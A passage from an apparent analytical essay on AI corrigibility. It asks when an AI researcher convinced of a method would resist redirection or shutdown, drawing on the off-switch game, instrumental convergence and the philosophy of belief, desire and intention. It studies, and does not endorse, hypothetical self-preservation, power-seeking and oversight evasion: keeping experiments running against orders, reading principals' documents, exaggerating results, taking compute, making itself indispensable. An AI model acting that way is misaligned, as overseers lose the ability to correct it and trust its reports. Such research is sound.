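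But it could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right by studying the humans, and then pursue that goal itself. If it could achieve 95% that way, it would rather do this than shut down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their model, in which the human's decision about the off switch is the robot's only source of information. If the robot has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from them and then decide.

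Making the AI believe that it can't learn which goal is right doesn't help. The AI defers because it thinks that what humans do depends on the right goal, and if it does, the AI can learn the goal by watching them. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the AI will eventually act on the average of the remaining possible goals, as if it had a fixed goal. A sufficiently capable AI could also predict that it will end up not wanting to defer, and so stop deferring before it has learned anything more.

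A research AI might behave similarly on a smaller scale. If its principals told it to stop working on activation-reading and it was unsure why, it could keep its experiments running while it read their planning documents to learn their aims. Once it understood those aims as well as they did, and knew more about the experiments, it would learn very little from their order. In terms of the rule, its judgement keeps improving while q stays the same.

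Defenders of the approach reply that an AI in this position might be right to refuse. Suppose the humans' true goal is among those the AI considers possible. If staying on would in fact serve that goal better, switching the AI off is a mistake by the humans' own standards. If it wouldn't, the AI has a false belief, and a more capable AI should have fewer of those. On this view, the remaining difficulties are giving the AI a prior that doesn't rule out the true goal and keeping its beliefs accurate when competition pushes designers to reward effective action instead.

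Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example of the first difficulty. An AI built to satisfy human preferences plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour, and is unsure only about which colour that is. It could ask people about colours for years without considering that they might not want the paperclips.

A more sceptical reader could accept much of this reply but still think it concedes the main point. If an AI will eventually act on whatever it concludes about human goals, the outcome depends on whether that conclusion is right. Many researchers wanted corrigibility so that they wouldn't have to solve the problem of getting the AI to the right conclusion first. Uncertainty might still help for a while, if AI systems can still learn much more about what people want, but it doesn't remove the problem.

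The sceptical response seems right about what uncertainty can guarantee. The defenders' reply shows that some resistance would benefit the principals, but they would need a way to identify it. Deference can also come from sources other than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an AI learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask, so its incentive to accept oversight doesn't come from doubt about what the human wants.

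### When the AI has seen more than its principals

An AI researcher will often have seen evidence that its principals haven't, such as thousands of experimental logs that they know only from a summary. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference in evidence alone can lead an AI to bypass a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

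In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either an old or a new operating system, and only she knows which. An AI has some code for the job, written for either the old system or the new one, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
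| New system | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks before running the code. The human doesn't know which code the AI has, so her best policy is to say yes only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The pair can raise the average to 7/4 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Neither makes a mistake, and a human who understood the situation would agree to this policy in advance.

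An AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows, and it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more information makes the AI defer less. In a version with three operating systems, once the human could tell all three apart, an AI that had always asked began to run one kind of code without asking. The extra information let the two coordinate on a better policy that involved less asking.

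The result most useful for research is that the AI can always defer if it can first tell the human everything it has observed. An AI that knows why activation-reading is about to work can show its principals the evidence instead of resisting. But the result assumes that the principals can take in all the evidence and reason about it perfectly, which people reading a summary of thousands of experiments can't do. When the AI can't communicate everything it has observed, letting it say more can even make it defer less.

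### Who can check the two numbers

Comparing p and q is of little use unless someone can find out their values, which is particularly hard when choosing between research directions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, includes steering a body of research among "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

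One historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to abandon it. A physicist who rejected the aether in 1880 would have been right to trust their own judgement over the profession's, but someone who rejected accepted physics for bad reasons would have been just as confident.

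Physics recovered because later experiments exposed the error. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this, because people could wrongly conclude that an AI is safe and deploy it before anyone finds the mistake.

The AI's side of the comparison is no easier to check. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, so an AI's case for its direction may be most persuasive where it is wrong. An AI can also become too confident by counting the same evidence several times. Suppose it starts at even odds and runs five experiments, each seeming to double the odds in favour of its direction. Its credence rises to 0.97. If all five rely on the same faulty measure of lying and together deserve the weight of one, its credence should be 0.67. If its principals are right 80% of the time, it would want to resist at 0.97 and comply at 0.67.

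Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research projects that people finished after the agents' training data ends, so the answers are known but the agents haven't seen them. Giving people and AI systems the same half-finished projects and asking which direction to pursue would give rough estimates of both p and q. The estimates would cover only finished projects, which probably had clearer answers than most. When an AI complies with a redirection in ongoing research, usually nobody learns whether the direction it abandoned would have worked.

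Principals therefore have to decide how far to trust a number they can't verify. Suppose an AI reports a credence of 0.9, and its principals are right 80% of the time. Letting the AI overrule them raises the share of correct choices to 90% if it is calibrated, but lowers it to 60% if it is overconfident and right only 60% of the time. They should therefore let it overrule them only if they are more than two-thirds sure that it is calibrated. An AI that gave itself a one in three chance of being this overconfident would have to lower its credence to 0.8, and would then gain nothing by resisting. But an AI that is overconfident about its research may well be overconfident about its calibration too.

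## How the argument relates to instrumental convergence

The calculations so far did not assume that AI systems generally tend to resist human control. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that they do, because agents with very different terminal goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation. The argument about conviction starts from different assumptions and can hold even if this thesis is false, although it looks like a special case of it.

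### The thesis as Omohundro and Bostrom stated it

Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with a robot built to play chess. In the passage that Clark quotes, Omohundro predicts that without special precautions the robot will resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. He attributes this behavior to the nature of goal-driven systems rather than to explicit programming, and calls such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One such drive is to preserve the agent's utility function, the formal description of its goals.

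Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012. Some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both theses are true, people can't assume that an intelligent AI will share their goals, but they can still predict some of what it will do.

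Goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present goals from being changed, is the instrumental goal closest to resisting redirection. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, illustrates it with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. If the agent came to want as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so by its present standards it should prevent the change. An AI that wants activation-reading to succeed has the same reason to avoid retraining that would make it stop caring about that success.

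Redirection changes only the AI's assignment and leaves its goals intact. An AI committed to reading a model's activations still wants that method to work after it is told to question the model instead. It objects because it can no longer pursue that goal.

A partisan might even give up its goal to keep its assignment. Suppose its principals let it either move to the other method or stay on activation-reading and be retrained to be indifferent to the result. If indifference wouldn't make its work any worse, the partisan should choose the retraining, because activation-reading then keeps its 0.6 chance of success.

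### What each argument assumes and predicts

The convergence thesis is meant to apply when we don't know an agent's goals. Tarsney models this ignorance by drawing the agent's goals at random. The draw favours no outcome and can produce any set of preferences except indifference to everything. A means is convergent, in the sense most useful for prediction, if such an agent is more likely to choose it than the alternative.

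The conviction argument starts from one known goal and an order that directly frustrates it, so it doesn't depend on what most agents would do. Even if 99 out of 100 randomly drawn goals gave an agent no reason to resist a reassignment, the partisan's goal could be the hundredth. Clark answers critics of convergence in a similar way. He derives an agent's reason to avoid human override from a goal it already holds, so he doesn't need to assume anything about how goals are distributed. He concedes that this shows the agent has an incentive but not how strong it is, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

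The conviction argument depends on evidence that a particular AI cares about a particular research direction, and such evidence may not exist. Someone who accepts the convergence thesis can warn about an AI without knowing its goals.

The two arguments also make different predictions. In the table, the middle column assumes that the convergence thesis is true.

| What the principals do | Agent with unknown goals | Partisan of activation-reading |
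|---|---|---|
| Reassign it and leave its direction to nobody | No clear prediction | Reason to resist |
| Shut it down and give its direction to an equally good successor | Reason to resist | No reason to resist |
| Retrain it to want something else but keep it on its direction | Reason to resist | No reason to resist if its work stays as good |
| Offer it more computing power | Reason to accept | Reason to accept if its direction can use it |

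If nobody else could continue its work, a partisan would have a reason to resist shutdown, but only to protect that work. Evidence that an AI accepts shutdown therefore doesn't show that it would accept reassignment.

### What can be predicted about an agent with unknown goals

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the convergence thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by giving each way the world might turn out a number for how much she wants it. He draws these numbers at random and asks which act would be best for her in a given decision. When she has n options, an act counts as convergent in a weak sense if her chance of choosing it is greater than 1/n.

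In a one-off choice between two acts, an AI with unknown desires is as likely to prefer one as the other, because for any desires that favour one act, there are equally likely desires that favour the other. On this model, not knowing an AI's goals gives no reason to expect it to resist a particular reassignment rather than comply, so the prediction that a partisan will resist comes entirely from knowing what it wants.

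Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires and acts that give her more choices later. To see why she tends to preserve her desires, suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her take the first prize. There are three possible outcomes: the first prize with her old desires, the second prize with her old desires, and the first prize with her new desires. If the values she now assigns to these outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the one she values most. Keeping her desires lets her choose between two of the three, so it is the better option two times in three.

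He finds no such bias toward survival, resources, cognitive enhancement or better technology. Wanting more choices isn't the same as wanting to survive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she faces the same choice again. If her desires are drawn at random and she can commit to a plan, then, all else equal, she is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because most of the available plans begin with playing.

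This undermines much of the convergence thesis, but the conviction argument doesn't depend on those parts. Gallow also grants, before setting the point aside, that training an AI for a task may make a desire to do that task more likely than any other desire it could have. That would be a reason not to treat its desires as random, and it would support the conviction argument's first premise, that the AI prefers worlds where its direction succeeds.

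One of Gallow's criticisms does apply to both arguments. He points out that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work. The formula for the gain from resisting already accounts for drawbacks like these.

Tarsney defends a limited version of convergence. He defines power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first.

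This gives many AIs some reason to want control over their own assignments. An AI that chooses its own work can still do whatever its principals would have asked, and other things too. Gallow's bias toward later choices also supports this conclusion. So convergence can explain why an AI would want to escape its principals' authority over assignments in general, but not why it would object to leaving activation-reading. But an AI that escaped that authority would probably lose the computers and data its principals provide. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve tradeoffs like this, and that his definitions often don't determine which of two positions is more powerful.

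An example with four possible outcomes illustrates his proof of this. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is certain to get a result it likes, because the second gives it at most a 5/6 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Predicting which position an agent will probably choose therefore requires knowing something about its goals.

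The conviction argument avoids a limitation of the convergence thesis because it specifies the agent's goal. A partisan of activation-reading is like an agent satisfied by only one outcome, so it would rather improve the odds that activation-reading succeeds than protect itself against some other failure.

### Whether an agent can rationally abandon its goal

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rational agents need not preserve their goals. In a simplified version of one of its examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall unfinished.

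Southan and colleagues argue that Marian was never irrational about means. She painted the wall on the first day, when she wanted it blue, and stopped on the second, when she no longer did. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and deny only that an agent has to keep it. Criticising Marian for giving up a worthwhile goal would be a criticism of her ends, whereas the convergence thesis is only about choosing means to whatever ends an agent has.

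An obvious reply is that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants the wall blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button, but doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues answer that an agent isn't required to secure a means when that means is the goal itself. By the time the wall is left unpainted, Marian no longer has the goal that this would frustrate. But her mistake doesn't depend on what she wants later. If she had thrown away her only brush on the first day, she would have been irrational as soon as she did it, and her goal was just as necessary for finishing the wall.

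Another reply is that the answer depends on how an agent evaluates its future. V₀ is what the agent values now, and Vₜ is what it will value at a later time t. An agent that maximises the expected total of V₀ over all future times will normally protect its present goals, because a future self with different goals would do less to promote what it values now. An agent that maximises the expected total of Vₜ judges each moment by the goals it will have then, so it has no reason to protect its present goals and would readily replace them with ones that are trivially easy to satisfy. Such an agent would make a poor researcher, because it would switch to an easier goal instead of working towards a difficult result.

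Both replies seem right for the kind of agent the conviction argument assumes, one that chooses acts by their expected results, judged by what it wants now. Even if Southan and colleagues are right about Marian, their point doesn't apply to redirection. Suppose that on the second day Marian still wants the wall blue, but her employer sends her to paint a fence. She now has a goal and isn't taking the means to it. A partisan moved to questioning the model is in the same position every day it works there. The timing problem therefore counts against goal-content integrity, and so against part of the convergence thesis, but it doesn't weaken the conviction argument.

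The AI could also resolve the conflict by complying and no longer wanting activation-reading to succeed. According to Southan and colleagues, this would involve no failure of instrumental rationality. Principals might try to bring this about by retraining the AI when they reassign it. But an AI that may rationally give up a goal won't necessarily do so. If it would rather keep the goal, it has a reason to resist the retraining as well as the reassignment.

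### What it means to promote a goal

Many philosophers hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Someone who wants to stay dry has a reason to put up an umbrella if it will keep the rain off. Bostrom claims that even an AI that only wants to calculate the decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. This requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's thesis therefore needs an account of what promoting a goal is. Sharadin considers accounts based on probability and accounts based on how well an act fits a goal, and concludes that neither supports Bostrom's claim.

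The conviction argument also involves instrumental reasons, so "promoting a direction" needs a definition. Suppose an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. Whether resisting promotes the direction then depends on what resisting is compared with. Before the order, the partisan gave activation-reading a 0.6 chance of success. If it complies and nobody else takes over, the chance is 0. If it resists and has an even chance of staying, the chance is 0.3. Resisting therefore makes success more likely than complying would, but less likely than it was before the order.

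An agent deciding whether to resist an order only needs to compare resisting with complying, because it can't go back to a time before the order. It can compare the expected results of these options without a theory of promotion. This seems to protect the conviction argument from Sharadin's objection, as long as anyone making the argument states what they are comparing resistance with. Gallow and Tarsney also compare expected results directly, so the objection is less of a problem for their versions of instrumental convergence than for Bostrom's.

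### When some of an AI's goals favour compliance

An AI may have many goals, and staying in operation could help with some while conflicting with others. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the convergence thesis considers goals one at a time. An AI that wants both to finish a task and to respect people's preferences might achieve more of what it wants overall by shutting down when asked. Thorstad concludes that nobody can infer from a single goal that an AI will resist shutdown without knowing its other goals and how much weight it gives each.

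This weakens the conviction argument too. Suppose an AI divides its concern between making activation-reading succeed and following its principals' current instructions. In the earlier example, the partisan gained 0.25 by resisting and the instruction-follower lost 0.55. If w is the share of concern for activation-reading, then:

gain from resisting = 0.25w − 0.55(1 − w) = 0.8w − 0.55

The AI gains by resisting only if w is above about 0.69, so an AI that cared twice as much about activation-reading as about following instructions would still comply.

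However, some benevolent goals do not favour compliance. Clark argues that an AI that cares about human welfare has a reason not to harm people, but may also have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it. If the AI thinks a working lie detector would benefit its principals, concern for their welfare might lead it to keep working on activation-reading against their orders. Its other goals would favour leaving the project only if it also cared about its principals' control over the project or about following instructions.

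Tarsney partly defends instrumental convergence. He allows that an agent might dislike seeking power in itself. But if nobody knows what the agent wants, it is no more likely to dislike power than to like it, so agents might still choose power more often than not. This argument is harder to apply to real AI systems because developers train them to follow instructions, which should make goals that favour compliance more common than they would be in a random draw.

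Thorstad's objection therefore weakens both arguments, but it weakens the convergence thesis more, because that thesis was supposed to predict behaviour without any knowledge of an AI's goals. The conviction argument already requires some of that knowledge, and researchers could try to estimate how much weight an AI gives its research direction by testing what it will give up to keep pursuing it.

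Thorstad also points out that arguments about existential risk need a stronger claim than convergence provides. They require that agents would avoid shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would itself frustrate many possible goals. The conviction argument doesn't require this, because it could apply even to a dispute over two weeks of computing time.

### When a favoured direction gives an AI reason to seek power

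The two arguments apply together when an AI needs resources or influence to make its research direction succeed. Suppose activation-reading needs twelve more months of work, and each month there is a 5% chance that the principals will permanently redirect the AI. The chance of no redirection during the year is 0.95¹², or about 0.54. If nobody else would continue the work, the risk of redirection alone lowers the chance that the partisan's work on activation-reading succeeds from 0.6 to about 0.32, a loss of nearly half.

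Clark calls this kind of loss a discount that human override imposes on an agent's goal. A partisan that expects several redirections could do better by making them less likely than by resisting each one. It could become the only system that understands the experiments, or gain influence over the people who set priorities.

The partisan AI also has a reason to want more computing power. If doubling its computing budget would raise activation-reading's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.7, the increase is worth 0.1 to the AI. Asking for it openly isn't resistance, and human researchers often ask for bigger budgets. Exaggerating its results to get the increase, or taking another team's computing time without permission, would be a problem.

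A solver might make the same request, but it would want the computing power to go to questioning if questioning could make better use of it, while a partisan would still want it for activation-reading. Tarsney notes that one agent can have power without reducing another's. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone's suggestion, each has complete control over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, as would happen with two partisans of different methods sharing one computing budget.

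How much power a partisan wants depends on its project. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire resources would only delay the milk. A partisan that is a week from finishing similarly has little use for a bigger laboratory, while one facing years of uncertain work could use a lot of computing power and a long-term guarantee that nobody will redirect it.

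Replying to comments on a draft of his paper, Gallow describes two biases that conflict when an agent with unknown desires considers seeking power. More of its possible plans involve seeking power, because power leads to further choices, but those plans also leave more to chance. He says he doesn't know which bias is stronger. A partisan's case doesn't require a general answer, because anyone who knows its goal can ask how much a given resource would improve its chances of success and what it would risk to get that resource.

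Tarsney expects the instrumental convergence thesis to be most useful for predicting how agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power will behave. Where many powerful actors compete, seeking power is risky and closes off other options, so the thesis may be little help in predicting what an agent will do. An AI system doing research on computers its principals control is much closer to this competitive situation. If it seeks power to further its research direction, it will more likely try to get a longer run, a larger budget or a say in next year's priorities than try to take over the laboratory.

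## Whether conviction can be a belief without being a wish

The partisan expects activation-reading to work and also wants it to. The calculations so far have treated these separately, as a credence of 0.6 and a stake that may be large, small or absent. This assumes that an AI can have the credence without the stake. The usual philosophical account of belief and desire allows this for a single belief. A researcher's conviction is harder to classify as a belief or a desire, because researchers often commit themselves to ideas they think are probably false.

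### Fitting the world and changing it

Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains that a belief should fit the world, and is true or false depending on whether it does. With a desire, the world should come to fit the attitude, and the desire is unsatisfied until it does. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list says tea and the man buys coffee, the man has made a mistake. If he buys coffee and the detective writes "tea", the detective has made the mistake. The AI's credence is like the detective's record, and the partisan's goal is like the shopping list.

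Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, examine Michael Smith's attempt to turn the direction of fit metaphor into a test. When someone perceives that a claim is false, a belief in the claim tends to disappear, whereas a desire for it to be true tends to last and to push the person to make it true. Principals could try this test on an AI by showing it a run of failed activation experiments. Its credence in the method should fall, while any desire to make the method succeed should remain.

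Sobel and Copp think the test misclassifies too many cases. Fred sees black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but he is still sure it won't rain, which is a stubborn belief rather than a wish. Sue really wants the 49ers, an American football team, to win, but she stops wanting it when they start losing. So an AI whose conviction survives bad results may just be reasoning badly, and an AI that gives up its method after bad results may have been a partisan until then. A more revealing test is to improve the alternative's prospects, which sways a solver but not a partisan.

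*Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends the view, which philosophers take from David Hume, that neither beliefs nor desires move anyone to act without the other. People do what they believe will serve their desires, and without desires, nothing would move them towards one act rather than another. A forecaster's 70% credence in rain doesn't make her take an umbrella unless she minds getting wet.

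Lewis considers a case that seems to count against Hume. A philosophy department has to choose between Neiss, who is your old friend and a pleasure to work with, and Meane, who is neither but is slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, apparently against everything you want. Lewis replies that you do want to hire the best candidate, but that this desire is cold. Warm desires come with enthusiasm and cold ones don't, but both move people. An AI that writes about its method without enthusiasm could therefore still have a cold desire to pursue it.

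### Whether a desire could be a belief about what is good

Some of Hume's opponents think that wanting something is just believing it to be good. If they are correct, an AI's conviction that its research direction is right might already be a wish, and nobody could build an AI that had one without the other.

Lewis states a precise version of this idea, the "desire-as-belief thesis", and argues that it is inconsistent with decision theory. Under the thesis, how strongly a rational agent desires something equals the agent's credence that the thing would be good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, restate his argument using one further requirement, that learning that something is true shouldn't change how much the agent desires it. This requirement comes from how decision theory calculates desirability. Hájek and Pettit (2004) explain in *Desire Beyond Belief* that an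 outcome's desirability is an average over the ways it could come about, weighted by how likely each would be if the outcome were true. The calculation already supposes that the outcome is true, so finding out that it is true should make no difference.

The thesis and the requirement can both hold only if the agent's credence that an outcome would be good is the same whether or not it learns that the outcome is true. New evidence can easily break this condition. Suppose an AI starts with these credences about activation-reading:

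| | Success would be good | Success would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| It works | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| It fails | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The AI's credence that success would be good is 0.5, and would stay 0.5 if it learned that the method works. Suppose a reliable reviewer then tells it only that the method won't turn out to be both workable and good. That removes the top left cell. The remaining cells add up to 0.7, so the credence that success would be good becomes 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. But if the AI then learns that the method works, that credence drops to 0. On the desire-as-belief thesis, its desire also drops to 0, which violates the requirement.

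This contradiction can be avoided in several ways. Bradley and List would let the desire change. If a method's working is evidence about whether its success would be good, learning that it works should affect how much the agent wants it to succeed. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, says that a rational agent desires a thing to the extent of its expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory. In the example, the expected goodness of success, supposing it happens, falls to 0 as soon as the reviewer speaks, so it does not change later. Hájek and Pettit let what counts as good depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. Lewis had foreseen that move and thought it too easy to count for much.

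Lewis refuted only one exact formula, so beliefs about what is good may still be able to motivate. But none of these positions implies that believing something will happen makes one want it to happen. The belief that activation-reading will probably work is a prediction, not a belief about what is good, so an AI can hold it without wanting it to be true, even if Hume's opponents are right.

The dispute does matter when an AI is convinced that activation-reading is the "right" direction. The AI might mean that activation-reading is the most likely to succeed, or that people ought to pursue it. If Hume's opponents are correct, the second belief could move the AI to act without a separate desire. It would be safer to train an AI to predict which direction will succeed and leave judgments about what people ought to pursue to its principals. Lewis's result also doesn't guarantee that training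 will produce the belief without the desire. Two states can be logically distinct and still always occur together, as they might in an AI that developers have rewarded for both predicting success and achieving it.

### Working hard on something that will probably fail

In science, being convinced of a direction often doesn't mean believing it will succeed. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which is roughly treating it as established, from pursuing it, which is spending time on it. Pursuing a theory can make sense long before anyone should accept it. *Rationally warranted promise* develops this distinction by treating pursuit as a matter of expected costs and benefits.

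In 1977 Laudan proposed that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is making progress on its problems faster than its rivals. Suppose activation-reading caught 10% of a model's lies in January and 40% in June, while questioning went from 60% to 62%. Anyone who needs a lie detector in June should use questioning, but Laudan's rule favours working on activation-reading. Von Eckardt criticises the rule in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990). One difficulty the example suggests is that the early gains may have been the easy ones. Other philosophers look at how fertile an idea is, or at how coherent it could become.

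Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, argues that whether an experiment is worth doing depends on how much people would learn from it and how feasible it is, as well as on its chance of success. Suppose one method has a 20% chance of producing a lie detector that works on every model, which would be worth 10, and another has a 60% chance of producing one that works only on today's models, which would be worth 2. The expected values are 2 and 1.2. If both methods require the same resources, a scientist should choose the first, and she can work on it for years without deceiving herself about the odds.

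Which method a team should choose also depends on what other teams are doing. Suppose nine teams are reading activations, with a 60% chance of success between them, and a tenth would add almost nothing. If the tenth team instead tries an unrelated method with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one method works rises to 1 − (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.68, so the team does more good with the unrelated method even though it will probably fail.

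Principals therefore can't infer an AI's credence from how hard it works. But whether a direction is worth pursuing depends partly on budgets and on what other teams are doing, and principals often know more about these than the AI does. Their reliability *q* in the earlier rule should be higher on what to pursue than on what will work, so an AI whose conviction is about pursuit has more reason to give way.

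### Endorsing a theory without believing it

In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher describes an imaginary entomologist, Ellie, who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie agrees that this is more likely than the alternative, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. But few people are working on the signalling theory, so she takes it up. She defends it in print, sometimes asserts that it is true, and sticks with it despite objections. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

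Fleisher uses "endorsement" for an attitude that researchers can take toward a theory. A researcher who endorses a theory is disposed to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans research around it and stays committed to it under pressure. They must also not know that it is false, and they must aim to promote healthy inquiry. They may endorse a claim they think is probably false, though they shouldn't believe it, much as someone may make a guess they don't expect to be right.

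Committed advocates help a field make progress, and this justifies their commitment. Fleisher cites a dispute over small human-like skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores, which some researchers assigned to a new species and others to modern humans with a growth disorder. The disagreement led both sides to look for new evidence and re-examine old assumptions. Not every benefit to research counts as a reason to endorse a theory. Researchers may think better when they are well fed because their laboratory is near a good sandwich shop, but that is no reason to endorse the theory they work on.

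Endorsement shows that conviction doesn't require high credence, but it may still involve a stake in the theory being true. Fleisher writes that someone who endorses a theory "wants to see it turn out to be true". That would make Ellie a partisan with a low credence, which is close to the opposite of what principals need. However, this wish isn't one of his conditions for endorsement, and the aim of promoting healthy inquiry counts against it. If Ellie works on the signalling theory to promote healthy inquiry, she loses her main reason once twenty colleagues take it up, and she should then be fairly easy to redirect. In that case she resembles the solver, though her commitment may keep her on the theory for a while after the reason is gone.

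Endorsement also creates a communication problem. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that people who assert what they don't believe aren't insincere, because they deceive nobody. This is plausible among entomologists, who know how their colleagues talk, but less so for principals who read an AI's report to decide where to spend their computing budget. If the AI reports that activations reveal lying but has a credence of 0.2 in that claim, the principals need to know its credence.

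According to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey held that scientists' proper role is only to assign probabilities to hypotheses, without favouring any, so that other people can use them in their decisions. An AI that followed Jeffrey would lose the advocacy that Fleisher values. But Ellie argues for her theory at work and gives an honest estimate elsewhere. An AI could likewise argue for a method in its papers and report its credence whenever its principals have a decision to make.

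### A commitment that resists reconsideration

Some of what people call conviction may be an intention, in Michael Bratman's sense, rather than a belief or a wish about the outcome. A woman who badly wants to visit Rome may still be undecided about going. Once she intends to go, she treats the question as settled and starts looking at trains. In Bratman's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), people tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them and work out how to act on them. This helps them carry out long projects and coordinate with others and with their own future selves.

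Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for artificial agents. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how it works:

1. The agent stores its beliefs, desires and intentions separately.
2. When a new option conflicts with its current plan, the agent normally discards the option without considering it.
3. A quick check, the "filter override", can let a conflicting option through.
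4. The agent then deliberates about that option, and may still keep its plan.

Cariani gives the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical when a favourite artist announces a concert in Washington. The concert may be good enough to justify reconsidering the trip, even if the person still goes to New York. Deciding whether to reconsider has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything, so the agent will sometimes be wrong about which options deserve a second look. Cariani suggests reopening a plan when a conflicting option is valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, similarly specify how committed an agent is by the conditions under which it can drop its goals.

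An agent of this kind could persist with a research direction without much confidence in it. In the earlier example of a method that shows no gain until five parts are in place, an AI that intends to test all five will continue after four failures, provided those failures don't trigger the override. It doesn't need to become more confident that the method works, or to want it to work.

The AI does have to want to run the five tests, even if it has no wish about how they come out. Philosophers generally agree that intending to do something involves wanting to do it, at least in the thin sense in which anyone who tries to do something wants to do it. Some argue that intentions are just combinations of beliefs and desires. Cariani replies that this hardly matters to someone designing an agent, as long as intentions and ordinary desires play different roles in the agent.

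A commitment can also produce resistance without any stake in the result. Bratman holds that if people intend an end and believe that some means is necessary for it, they should intend the means too. Suppose the AI intends to finish all five tests, and its principals tell it to switch after the third. If it can finish only by ignoring them, keeping its intention while obeying the order would be incoherent. It could restore coherence either by resisting or by dropping the intention. In his later work, Bratman accepts that the requirement rules out only the incoherent combination and does not determine which part to give up.

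Whether an order to switch thwarts the AI's plan therefore depends on exactly what the AI intends. The order thwarts a plan to finish the tests whatever happens, but a plan to work on them until someone reassigns the AI ends as intended when the order comes. Triggering the override isn't enough, because that only makes the AI reconsider, and a partisan that reconsiders will still prefer to stay.

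Bratman also denies that having an intention is a further reason to carry it out. If it were, a bad decision could help justify itself. An AI that carelessly chose activation-reading shouldn't count that choice in the method's favour when its principals ask whether to continue.

### Whether finishing long tasks is already a kind of wanting

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the 2015 corrigibility paper, argued in 2023 that being able to complete long, difficult tasks and having wants are more or less the same thing. Plans keep running into obstacles, and an AI that drifted towards a new target at each one would rarely finish anything, so an AI that reliably finishes must keep returning to some target. Soares means wanting in a behavioural sense and makes no claim about what goes on inside the AI. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled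 to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

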